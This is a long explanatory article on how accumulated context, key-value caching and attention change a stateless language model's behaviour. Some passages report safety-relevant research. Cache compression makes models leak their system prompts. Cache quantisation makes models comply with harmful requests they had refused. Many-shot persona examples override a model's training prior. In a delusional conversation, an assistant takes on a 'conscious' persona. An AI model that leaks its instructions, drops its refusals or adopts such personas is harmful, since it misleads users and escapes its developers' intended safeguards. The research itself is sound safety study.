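# How accumulated context changes the behaviour of stateless language models

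## What a language model keeps between messages

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. The model itself keeps nothing from one message to the next, and the numbers that determine its behaviour do not change as people use it. An assistant several hundred messages into a conversation may still answer a question differently from one in a new conversation, because the model takes in the conversation so far with every new message. Researchers have studied how far this accumulated text changes behaviour, and which property of the text is responsible, through theory, controlled experiments, measurements inside models, replayed transcripts and reports from products in use.

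### From text to the next token

Models process text in units called tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token can be a single character such as "z" or a whole word such as "cat". Long words take several tokens, and 100 tokens come to about 60 to 80 English words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a probability:

p(next token | all text so far, weights)

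The vertical bar means "given". The weights are the numbers, billions in a large model, that determine how input text turns into probabilities. Software around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the reply, or the reply reaches a length limit. So even within a single reply, the model's input includes its own earlier words.

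A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The model first gives every possible token a raw score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Near zero, the model almost always chooses the highest-scoring token, while at 1 it uses the unadjusted probabilities. *Claude Fable 5*, a page in Amazon's AWS documentation, lists 1.0 as the only temperature that this Anthropic model accepts, so a developer who sends it the same text twice may well get two different replies.

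The weights come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts text well across a very large collection. Post-training adjusts them further and gives the model its assistant manner, refusals and safety habits. Most companies offer the public only the post-trained model, but Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, whose weights anyone can download, comes in both a pre-trained and a post-trained ("instruction-tuned") version. A model's training prior is the tendency it brings from all this training, before the text in front of it supplies any evidence for or against.

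Using a model does not alter its weights, but a company can train a new version and release it under the same product name. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, a study of how five models respond to a user's delusional beliefs, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) caution that providers sometimes release minor updates without public notice. If an assistant seems different after some weeks, the cause may therefore be new weights rather than a long conversation. The model is stateless in the sense that, for one fixed version under fixed settings, only the input text and the random draw can make two replies differ.

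### The fortieth message

When a user sends an assistant their fortieth message, the application combines the whole conversation into a single input for the model. The input starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The user's 39 earlier messages and the assistant's 39 replies follow in order, each labelled with its speaker, and the new message comes last. The model computes the first token of its reply from this entire input. The application adds the finished reply to its stored history and repeats the process for the forty-first message, with two more messages in the input.

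Developers access a language model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the Messages API is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. Anthropic also has a beta variant, message threads, in which its server stores the conversation and the application sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. With OpenAI's API, developers can similarly create a conversation object with a lasting identifier, or point to the previous response and let the server retrieve the earlier conversation.

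OpenAI calls this interface "stateful" but describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". These descriptions are consistent because the server, rather than the model, keeps the state. The server looks up the old messages and adds them to the input, and the model processes them as it would if the application had sent them. OpenAI accordingly charges for all the earlier tokens in the chain as input tokens, even when the developer sends only a pointer to them.

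Because each request resends the whole conversation, the model receives far more text than the conversation contains. The test conversation that Nicholls and colleagues used ran to 116 turns and about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 260 tokens a turn. At that rate, the fortieth request holds 79 messages and about 20,000 tokens. The first forty requests contain 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 79 messages, for a total of 1,600 messages and more than 400,000 tokens. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation with a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far.

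The system prompt must also be included in the input every time. OpenAI's guide *Text generation*, which has examples for GPT-5.5, warns that the "instructions" setting applies only to the current request. If a developer continues a conversation by pointing to the previous response, the instructions from earlier turns are not included. When an assistant stops following its instructions halfway through a conversation, the cause may therefore be an ordinary programming error rather than the length of the conversation.

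### What the product stores

A deployed assistant retains information. It shows yesterday's conversation and may use the user's name in a new chat. All of this is stored outside the model.

The simplest part is the conversation store, a database of past messages. The application's developers decide what to take from it for each call to the model. Google's *Manage application history* tells developers to store the history, select the relevant parts for each call, and cut more when the total gets too close to the model's limit, for instance by keeping fewer recent messages or shortening a summary of the older ones. (Replacing older text with a summary is called compaction.) The user may see the complete conversation on the screen while the model receives only part of it. With cross-chat memory, the product also inserts notes or excerpts from earlier conversations into a new one, and the model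 receives them as additional input text.

Agents can also store notes in files. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. The model produces a command, the software carries it out and appends the result to the input, and the model continues. The input can fill quickly, mostly with text from tools and the model itself rather than from a person. AWS describes Claude Fable 5 as able to work on its own on tasks that take several days. Anthropic reports that on long tasks the model uses its own notes to improve its outputs, and that it stays focused across millions of tokens, which is more than its input can hold at once. When an agent opens a notes file, the text enters the input and can influence what follows. If somebody edits the file overnight, the model has no other copy to check it against.

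### Deleting the history

A conversation in OpenAI's documentation shows what statelessness implies. A user asks for a joke, the assistant tells one, and the user writes, "Explain why this is funny." With all three messages in the input, the model can explain the joke. If the application sends only the third, "this" no longer refers to anything, and the likely reply is a request for the joke.

Call the messages m₁, m₂ and m₃. The model draws its reply from p(reply | m₁, m₂, m₃, weights) when the history is included and from p(reply | m₃, weights) when it is deleted. The second distribution also applies when a stranger opens a new chat under the same system prompt and types the same sentence, because the model retains nothing of the joke. Deleting the history therefore completely restores fresh-context behaviour, where a fresh context is an input with nothing before the current message except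 standing instructions.

A fresh context restores the model's original probabilities for each reply, but the reply itself can still vary. If a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" in seven of ten fresh contexts, a single "no" at the end of a long conversation is weak evidence that the conversation affected the answer, since three of ten fresh contexts would also have produced "no". An investigator has to sample many replies both in fresh contexts and after the long conversation, then compare how often each answer occurs.

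The deletion must also be complete. Opening a new chat in a consumer product removes the old conversation from the input but may leave cross-chat memory in place, in which case the assistant still receives text about the user. Two people who ask the same assistant the same question in new chats may therefore be testing it on different inputs.

When material in the input changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, researchers call this in-context learning. If a user types three product names, each followed by a two-word slogan, and then a fourth name alone, the model will probably supply a two-word slogan. Without the three examples, it would more likely describe the product or ask what the user wants. The model follows the format only because the examples are in its input, so the word "learning" misleadingly suggests a lasting change.

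### How much text fits

The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It generally includes both the input and the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the model of that name, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

The first ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, and after a handful of exchanges it could no longer access the earlier material, as Nicholls and colleagues recount. Current windows are about 250 times larger. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for all four of its current models, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives the same figure for Google's model, citing the model card that Google DeepMind published with it in November 2026. Google's previous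 generation already had a window this size, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, but not every company's did.

| Model | Released | Context window (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, original version | November 2022 | 4,096 | Nicholls and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128,000 | Nicholls and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1,048,576 (input) | Google |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 2,000,000 | Nicholls and colleagues |
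| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 200,000 | Nicholls and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 400,000 | Nicholls and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | NDTV Profit |

Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. By that measure, the first ChatGPT could process about 10 pages at once, and current models can process about 2,500.

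The small early windows unintentionally limited how much influence a conversation could build up over the model, because the beginning of a long conversation kept dropping out of the input. The 30,000-token test conversation of Nicholls and colleagues would have filled the original window seven times over, but it takes up about three per cent of a million-token window. They argue that the kind of delusions they study, which develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges with an assistant, could not have taken their present form without this growth. Larger windows were plausibly necessary, but this does not show that length itself causes the harm, since a larger window also holds more of what the user and the assistant have written.

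### Amount, content and authorship

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a business plan is sound and gets a cautious answer. After they discuss the plan for 200 messages, the user asks again, and the assistant warmly approves. There are at least three possible explanations for this change.

The amount of text may be responsible. If so, about 50,000 tokens of any text between the system prompt and the question would have had a similar effect, which an investigator could test by replacing the discussion with an equally long one about gardening. Or the content may be responsible, meaning the particular facts, arguments and requests that came up. In that case, putting the same points in one short message should change the answer about as much. The remaining possibility is that authorship matters, because the model's own replies grew a little warmer each time and the latest reply continues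 that pattern. An investigator could test this by keeping every word but presenting the assistant's side as somebody else's advice that the user has pasted in.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and they call for different remedies. Shortening the history helps when the amount of text causes the change, but it does little when the cause is a single paragraph that survives the cut. Some changes are also appropriate. If the user shared a signed contract at message 120, an assistant that gave the same answer as before would be ignoring evidence.

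Nicholls and colleagues put their test questions to each model with no history, with the first 50 turns of a delusional conversation, and with all 116 turns. The full history is longer than the 50-turn version, but it also contains more assistant turns and is more extreme. By its end, the assistant has taken the name "Anima" and claims an emergent consciousness, and the user believes that he can edit reality as its system administrator. A difference between the 50-turn and 116-turn conditions could therefore come from the extra length, the escalation, or the larger number of replies labelled as the assistant's. The design suits the study's question, which was how models respond as a delusional conversation deepens, but isolating the effect of length would require a neutral conversation of 116 turns.

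Text labelled as the assistant's may not have been written by the model that receives it. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves. (Its models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject only a "prefill", an assistant message placed last for the model to continue.) Nicholls and colleagues gave all five models under test a conversation in which an older model, GPT-5.0 Instant, had produced the assistant's messages, and presented those messages as each model's own. They note that the interface gives a model no formal basis for distinguishing such text from its own output. However, a model gives reasonable probability to text it generated, and may not do so for another model's prose. The effect of the label alone is therefore a separate finding from the effect of a model's own habits of phrasing, even if both are called self-conditioning, the influence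 of a model's earlier outputs on its later ones.

Many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and both Anthropic and OpenAI instruct developers to send it back unchanged with the rest of the history. An invented history normally lacks this reasoning. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface also discards stored reasoning once it detects that the developer has edited earlier turns, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Two histories with the same visible words can therefore give the model different inputs, so a researcher who replays only the visible words may not reproduce the original context.

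## How the key-value cache carries a conversation

Most large language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). In a transformer, earlier text influences the next token through an operation called attention, and the key-value cache stores the parts of that calculation that the model will reuse. Some effects of a long conversation follow from this design, while others depend on how a particular model was trained.

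### Attention step by step

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, uses 4,096 numbers for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the most recent token's vector to compute the probabilities for the next token.

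To compute attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by each of three weight matrices, producing three shorter vectors called the token's query, key and value. The calculation for token i then runs as follows.

1. Every token j up to and including i receives a score, the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of their length d: sⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ)).
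3. The output is the weighted sum of the values: a₁v₁ + … + aᵢvᵢ.

If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79 per cent of the weight and the others get just under 11 per cent each. Researchers say that token i "attends to" the tokens with large weights.

Suppose an assistant tells a joke and the user asks it to explain why "this" is funny. If the query for "this" matches the keys of the joke's tokens, their values dominate the sum, and the vector for "this" then contains information about the joke. Each layer performs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each head has its own matrices, so one can link a pronoun to its referent while another tracks something else. The model also encodes each token's position, because the formula alone would give the same result for the earlier tokens in any order.

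Each token attends only to itself and to the tokens before it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of zero. The original transformer, built for translation, also had an unmasked part, in which every word of the source sentence could attend to every other. Chat models generally use only the masked part.

### Why the server can store past tokens

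Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens and the model adds another. Because of the mask, the new token cannot affect the first 1,000 vectors in the first layer, so they enter the second layer unchanged. The same is true in every later layer. Their keys and values therefore stay the same, and the server can store them. It does not need the old queries again. For token 1,001, it computes one new query, key and value per head, compares the query with the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache.

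The argument works only for text added at the end. Above the first layer, a token's key and value contain information from the tokens before it, so if a developer changes one word of the system prompt, or deletes message 10 of 80, the server has to recompute the keys and values of every token after that point.

Old entries also never change when later text arrives. Suppose a user gives a project's budget as €50,000 in message 5 and corrects it to €5,000 in message 90. The entries for message 5, and for the long discussion based on the wrong figure, stay the same. Recomputing them would make no difference, because the mask hides message 90 from every token before it. The correction can only work through its own keys and values, when later tokens attend to it more strongly than to the wrong figure. If the assistant then rewrites the project plan, the entries for the new version can reflect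 the correction, but the old plan remains in the input.

### Dropping the cache and recomputing it

The text and the weights fully determine what the cache contains, even though it looks like a memory that the model builds up during a conversation. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. Each model generated 30 tokens with a cache and again without one, always choosing the most probable token, and produced identical text both times.

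Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 + 4 gives 1,230 from left to right, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,240 if the two 4s are added first. A server that reads stored entries may add numbers in a different order from one that recomputes them. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) measured the effect on three models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The cached and uncached calculations chose different tokens in about 1.1 per cent of cases with 16-bit numbers and in none with 32-bit numbers.

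Their paper also reports that cached and uncached text differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs on school mathematics problems, but this is weak evidence about ordinary use. The models solved fewer than 7 per cent of the problems in every condition. The average difference between the cached and uncached probabilities was also about 100 times larger than in the paper's smaller test of the same models, and rounding alone does not readily explain that gap.

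Rounding can also vary even when nobody alters the cache. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a Qwen model 1,000 requests about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. The model still produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When Thinking Machines replaced the software with a version that keeps this order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

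A small rounding difference can change which token the model chooses, and the model then continues from that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that such differences early in a model's reasoning can lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different answer. This noise also occurs in fresh contexts, so comparing many replies from fresh and long contexts already allows for it.

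### How large the cache gets

For every token, the cache holds one key and one value in each layer and each key-value head:

size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes, so the keys and values for each token take up 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes up 16 GiB, slightly more than the weights, which need about 15 GiB at the same precision. Groups of four query heads share keys and values, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. The cache would be four times larger if each of the 32 query heads had its own.

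A smaller model does not necessarily have a smaller cache. Qasim and colleagues calculate 136 KiB per token for Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has about half as many weights but a head dimension of 256. At 128 KiB per token, the cache for the 30,000-token conversation in Nicholls and colleagues' study of delusions would take up about 3.7 GiB, and the cache for a million tokens would take up 122 GiB.

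A server can use one copy of the weights for all its users, but each conversation needs its own cache, though conversations that begin with the same text can share the cache for that text. The server must read a conversation's cache for every token it generates. Operators therefore have a strong reason to shrink the cache, and some ways of doing so change the model's behaviour.

### Does more text drown out an instruction?

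The attention weights in a head always add up to 1, so adding text leaves less weight for the earlier text. If a system prompt contains a 50-token instruction and all tokens have equal scores, the instruction gets 5 per cent of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.05 per cent in a context of 100,000.

To keep its 5 per cent, the instruction needs higher scores than the rest. If each of its tokens scores Δ more than every other token, its share is

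50 exp(Δ) / (50 exp(Δ) + 99,950)

Setting this to 0.05 gives exp(Δ) ≈ 105, so Δ is about 4.7. Every further tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to Δ.

| Tokens in the input | Instruction's share with equal scores | Score advantage needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 7.0 |

Trained heads can supply such advantages. Vaswani and colleagues explain why scores are divided by √d. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so the score after the division is typically between about −1 and 1. A key of typical length that points in the same direction as the query has a score of about √d, which is 11.3 for a dimension of 128. Unrelated text will rarely score 4.7 by chance, but training can adjust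 the matrices so that relevant tokens do.

If the highest and lowest attention scores among n tokens differ by δ, however, no single token can have a weight above exp(δ)/n. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that scores in a transformer with a finite vocabulary are bounded, so attention in every head that covers the whole input must eventually spread out as the input grows. How soon this matters depends on δ. In an input of a million tokens, no token can get more than about 2 per cent of the attention if δ is 10. If δ is 20, the bound is still above 100 per cent at that length, so it doesn't limit the weight a token can have.

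The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that how much the scores must be sharpened depends on how many competing tokens score close to the maximum. In the example above, a head that tracks instructions may give 99,000 tokens about gardening such low scores that they hardly reduce the instruction's share. A few thousand tokens of other instructions could reduce it much more.

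Researchers have tried to remove the pressure by changing the formula. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the input's length, so that differences between them grow with the text. In its translation experiments, this helped when a model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens had to translate longer ones, but made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths. This suggests that ordinary training already teaches a model to cope with the lengths it sees. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) used a similar rule in language models and reported better performance in long contexts and in finding key information. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so that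 a relevant token no longer needs a larger score advantage as the text gets longer.

Dilution can matter in practice at the lengths current products allow. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies the spreading of attention as the cause when models fail to find the right document in inputs of around a million tokens. However, searching thousands of documents is a severe test because many wrong ones resemble the right one. Following a standing instruction during a conversation on another subject may be easier.

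### When the server discards entries

The survey *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) sorts methods of saving cache memory into five families. One manages memory in small blocks, another shares entries between requests that begin with the same text, and a third moves entries to slower hardware. These three can leave the stored numbers unchanged. The other two discard entries (eviction) or store them less precisely (quantisation), so the model computes its reply from different numbers.

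Eviction policies differ in which tokens they discard. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps tokens that have received much attention so far, and SnapKV keeps those that receive much attention from the last few tokens of the prompt. In each case the model works from only part of the conversation, even if the application sends all of it.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five compression policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt contained a defence, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a directive, which set a checkable task such as answering in a particular language. They compressed only the system prompt's part of the cache, then either sent a normal request or asked the model to repeat its instructions.

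When the defence came first, the models generally kept following the directive even under heavy compression but began to reveal the system prompt. Leakage rose with compression, then fell at the highest levels because the cache no longer held enough of the prompt for the models to repeat. When the directive came first, the models soon followed it less well as compression increased. The number of cache entries that survived from each instruction explained much of this pattern. StreamingLLM and SnapKV, in particular, kept far more of whichever instruction came last.

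Chen and colleagues then made each policy discard the same fraction of both instructions. To score the change, they averaged the gain in following the directive and the reduction in leakage, each measured from 0 to 1. For Llama 3, the improvement was 0.22 with StreamingLLM but less than 0.01 with H2O, so uneven eviction accounts for only some of the damage. They compressed fixed prompts and did not test what happens when a server discards entries as a conversation proceeds.

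A growing conversation is harder to compress, because the server has to discard entries before the user's later questions arrive. If a user mentions a peanut allergy in message 4 and asks for a restaurant in message 60, the messages in between may give no sign that the allergy matters. *MemDecay* (2026) points out that an evicted token is unavailable when a later question makes it relevant. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso, 2026) proves that once attention can pick out individual tokens sharply, a compression method can outperform random sampling across the board only if it uses information about future queries.

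*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) notes that most benchmarks of long-range recall let the compression method use the question to select what to keep. High scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a method would work in a personal assistant, which has to compress the conversation before the user asks the question.

In the coding sessions reported in *PACE* (2026), an agent passed 2 of 75 checks with SnapKV and 30 with H2O. With SnapKV, it wrote well-formed Python but invented the names of classes, fields and constants, because none of the session's own names had survived in the cache. SnapKV had ranked the old definitions by their relevance to the current step, which was usually about something else. Its designers meant it for single long prompts with the question at the end, so the result reflects a use it wasn't designed for.

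Keeping the right entries in the cache is not always enough. In another test, *PACE* protected a session's important tokens, and more than 99 per cent of them stayed in Mistral-7B's cache. The agent still passed only 36 per cent of the checks at a distance of 90,000 tokens, down from 72 per cent at 2,000, while its recall of the session's facts fell from 100 to 83 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only five to ten sessions per distance, but the smaller drop in recall suggests that a model can repeat a fact on request without applying it in its work.

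Eviction can change an assistant's behaviour as a conversation grows, even if the model would have behaved consistently with a complete cache, because the server starts discarding entries only when the conversation exceeds its memory budget. If the server later loses the compressed cache and rebuilds a full one from the text, the assistant may recover details it seemed to have forgotten. Information from an evicted instruction may also remain in the keys and values of the tokens that followed it.

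### When the server stores entries less precisely

Quantisation keeps every token but rounds the stored numbers, for example from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the cache to about a quarter of its size. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, counted how many harmful requests each of eleven models complied with after quantisation, out of those it had refused with a full-precision cache.

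At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2 per cent of the requests it had previously refused. An operator could easily miss this, because the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8 per cent of its refusals at 4 bits but 58.1 per cent at 2 bits. Gemma-2-9B remained safe at 3 bits but lost 91.8 per cent at 2 bits. Qwen-2.5-7B was already damaged at 6 bits, where the share of prompts on which it followed every checkable instruction fell from 69.5 to 16.8 per cent. Its perplexity also rose about 1,800-fold at that setting, so it seems to have broken down generally, whereas Mistral's refusals weakened while the model otherwise seemed to work.

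Rounding explains this. With 4 bits, the software divides the range of values into 15 equal steps. If one component of the keys varies over a range of 150, each step is 10 wide, and another component that varies only between 0 and 4 always rounds to zero. Xu and colleagues argue that some models encode refusal partly in such small components. For Qwen, keeping just the first two layers at full precision reduced the loss of refusals at 4 bits from 90.3 to 1.9 per cent, but used 7 per cent more cache memory.

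The problem also appears outside simulations. When Qwen ran in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, one 8-bit cache setting reversed 30.3 per cent of refusals and a more precise one reversed 7.1 per cent. All the models in the study are small or medium-sized and several generations old, so the figures do not directly apply to current commercial assistants.

Cache quantisation is a poor explanation for drift. It affects the first message as well as later ones, and when Xu and colleagues put 512 to 8,192 tokens of filler before the requests, the losses from quantisation did not systematically increase. Two servers running the same weights may still behave differently from the first message if their cache settings differ, so a comparison of fresh and long contexts should use the same settings for both.

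### Sliding windows and fixed-size states

Some models are designed to have less detailed access to old text. In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, so the server can discard older keys and values without changing the result. Information can still travel further than one window, because each layer can carry it forward by another window. With a window of 1,000 tokens, a fact 20,000 tokens back needs about 20 such layers to reach the current token, and each layer has to preserve it.

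Designers therefore usually mix sliding windows with full attention. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers use sliding windows and the other 5 attend to the whole input. Once a conversation is longer than the window, only those 5 layers add to the cache, which then grows by about 20 KiB per token instead of 136 KiB. The model is trained with these windows, so it can learn to route important information through the full-attention layers. A model has no chance to adapt in this way if its server starts evicting cache entries only after training.

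Linear attention goes further and replaces the growing list of keys and values with a state of fixed size. In its simplest form, it drops the exponential from the attention formula and uses the dot product itself as the weight. The output for a query q can then be rearranged:

(q · k₁)v₁ + … + (q · kₙ)vₙ = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ) q

The part in brackets is a matrix that does not depend on the query, so the layer can add each new token to it and then discard the token's key and value. For keys and values with 128 components, the matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens in ordinary attention. The matrix stays that size even after a million tokens.

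This saving makes recall less exact. If the query equals k₃, the result contains v₃ multiplied by k₃ · k₃, but it also contains every other value multiplied by the overlap between its key and k₃. At most 128 keys can have no overlap with one another, so older content in a long conversation inevitably mixes together. Newer versions fade the old state or overwrite parts of it. If the state shrank by 0.1 per cent with every token, text from 10,000 tokens earlier would keep less than 0.01 per cent of its original strength, so these models usually compute the rate of fading from the text itself.

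Hybrid models combine such layers with full attention. If Llama 3.1 8B kept full attention in 8 of its 32 layers and used linear attention in the rest, its cache at 131,072 tokens would shrink from 16 GiB to about 4 GiB. The 8 layers could still look up exact wording, while the other 24 would use a fixed-size state that blends all the text so far. Each new token changes this state as a whole, whereas a cache only gains an entry, so a later correction can alter what the layer holds about earlier text. The model is still stateless between conversations, because each new conversation starts with an empty state and the same text rebuilds the same state.

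### What attention leaves to experiment

The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token. The labels that mark a message as the user's or the assistant's are also tokens, and they influence later text through their keys and values like any others. The architecture therefore allows a model to give its own earlier replies special weight but does not require it. The formula has no special term for the system prompt either, so a model has to learn in training to give the prompt's instructions priority.

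Attention weights also do not translate directly into behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and an instruction that gets 0.05 per cent of the attention in one head may get half of it in another. Even a small weight can matter if the value vector is large or if later layers amplify its effect. A calculation like the one for the 50-token instruction can show that a longer conversation reduces an instruction's share of attention, but not the length at which a model will stop following it.

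The architecture also does not determine the direction in which accumulated context changes a model's behaviour. An assistant that has discussed a business plan for 200 messages can attend to the user's enthusiasm, to the weak sales figures in message 30, or to its own increasingly warm replies. Training determines how it weighs them, including how far it treats earlier text as evidence of what should come next.

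## Why enough context can outweigh training

Suppose a user gives a model a list of sentences from financial news, each followed by a label that is wrong in a consistent way: good news is labelled "negative", bad news "neutral" and neutral news "positive". The list ends with an unlabelled sentence for the model to label. Training has given the model a strong tendency to call good news positive, and after a few examples it usually still does. After enough examples, it follows the user's scheme instead.

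*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains such changes as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. Here, training sets the starting probabilities, and the examples in the context are the evidence. In the researchers' calculation, the model's "belief" is a probability used to predict its output.

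### From prior to tipping point

Let c be the hypothesis that the labels follow the user's scheme, and c′ the hypothesis that they have their ordinary meaning. Bayes' rule then gives

p(c | examples) / p(c′ | examples) = p(c) / p(c′) × p(examples | c) / p(examples | c′)

The ratio of the two probabilities is the odds, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the evidence adds to the starting value. Bigelow and colleagues call the logarithm of the starting odds b, which is negative if training has made the behaviour unlikely.

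An ideal reasoner who sees only examples that fit c would add the same amount for each one. Language models gain less from each further example, and earlier measurements suggested that the gain shrinks as a power of the number of examples. The account therefore lets the nth example add A/n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. The total for N examples is approximately

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ A/(1−α) × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

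where γ stands for A/(1−α) and measures how strongly the examples count. Adding this to the prior gives the log odds of the new behaviour, and a standard conversion turns log odds into a probability:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + γN^(1−α))))

The second formula produces an S-shaped curve. While the log odds are far below zero, each further unit multiplies the probability by almost 2.7, but the probability is still tiny. Around zero, one unit is worth about 25 percentage points. Far above zero, the probability is already close to 100 per cent and can hardly rise. The tipping point N* is the number of examples at which the two behaviours are equally likely. There the log odds are zero, so γN^(1−α) = −b and

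N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In an invented case with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence from N examples is √N. The last column shows the same case with the prior doubled to −12.

| Examples (N) | Log odds for b = −6 | Probability for b = −6 | Probability for b = −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.0006% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 2% |
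| 100 | 4 | 98% | 12% |
| 144 | 6 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 256 | 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |

In this model, the probability of the new behaviour rises from 12 to 88 per cent between 16 and 64 examples, although no single example in that range has a special effect. Someone who tested the model with only nine examples would see the new behaviour in one reply out of twenty and might conclude that context could not outweigh training.

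Doubling b makes the starting odds about 400 times worse, yet the tipping point moves only from 36 to 144 examples. In this formula, a stronger prior delays the change, but enough consistent examples will outweigh any finite prior.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the account on Llama 3.1 8B and two models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their main tests used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each example consisted of a question about whether the model would say a particular statement, followed by the answer that fit the persona. Half of these answers were "yes" and half were "no", so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer. The researchers placed up to 128 examples in the context and measured the probability the model assigned to the persona's answer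 to a new question.

The researchers also varied activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the numbers inside one layer of the model to push its output towards a behaviour. In the formula, steering with strength m adds a·m to the log odds, just as a different training prior would. For each model and persona, they fitted four parameters (a, b, γ and α) to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths.

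The predictions correlated with the models' actual probabilities at 0.98 on held-out data. The held-out data included new steering strengths, but only numbers of examples that had already been used to fit the formula. The correlation therefore does not show that the formula can use measurements of a model with 10 examples to predict its behaviour with 100. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sequences of examples better than individual sequences.

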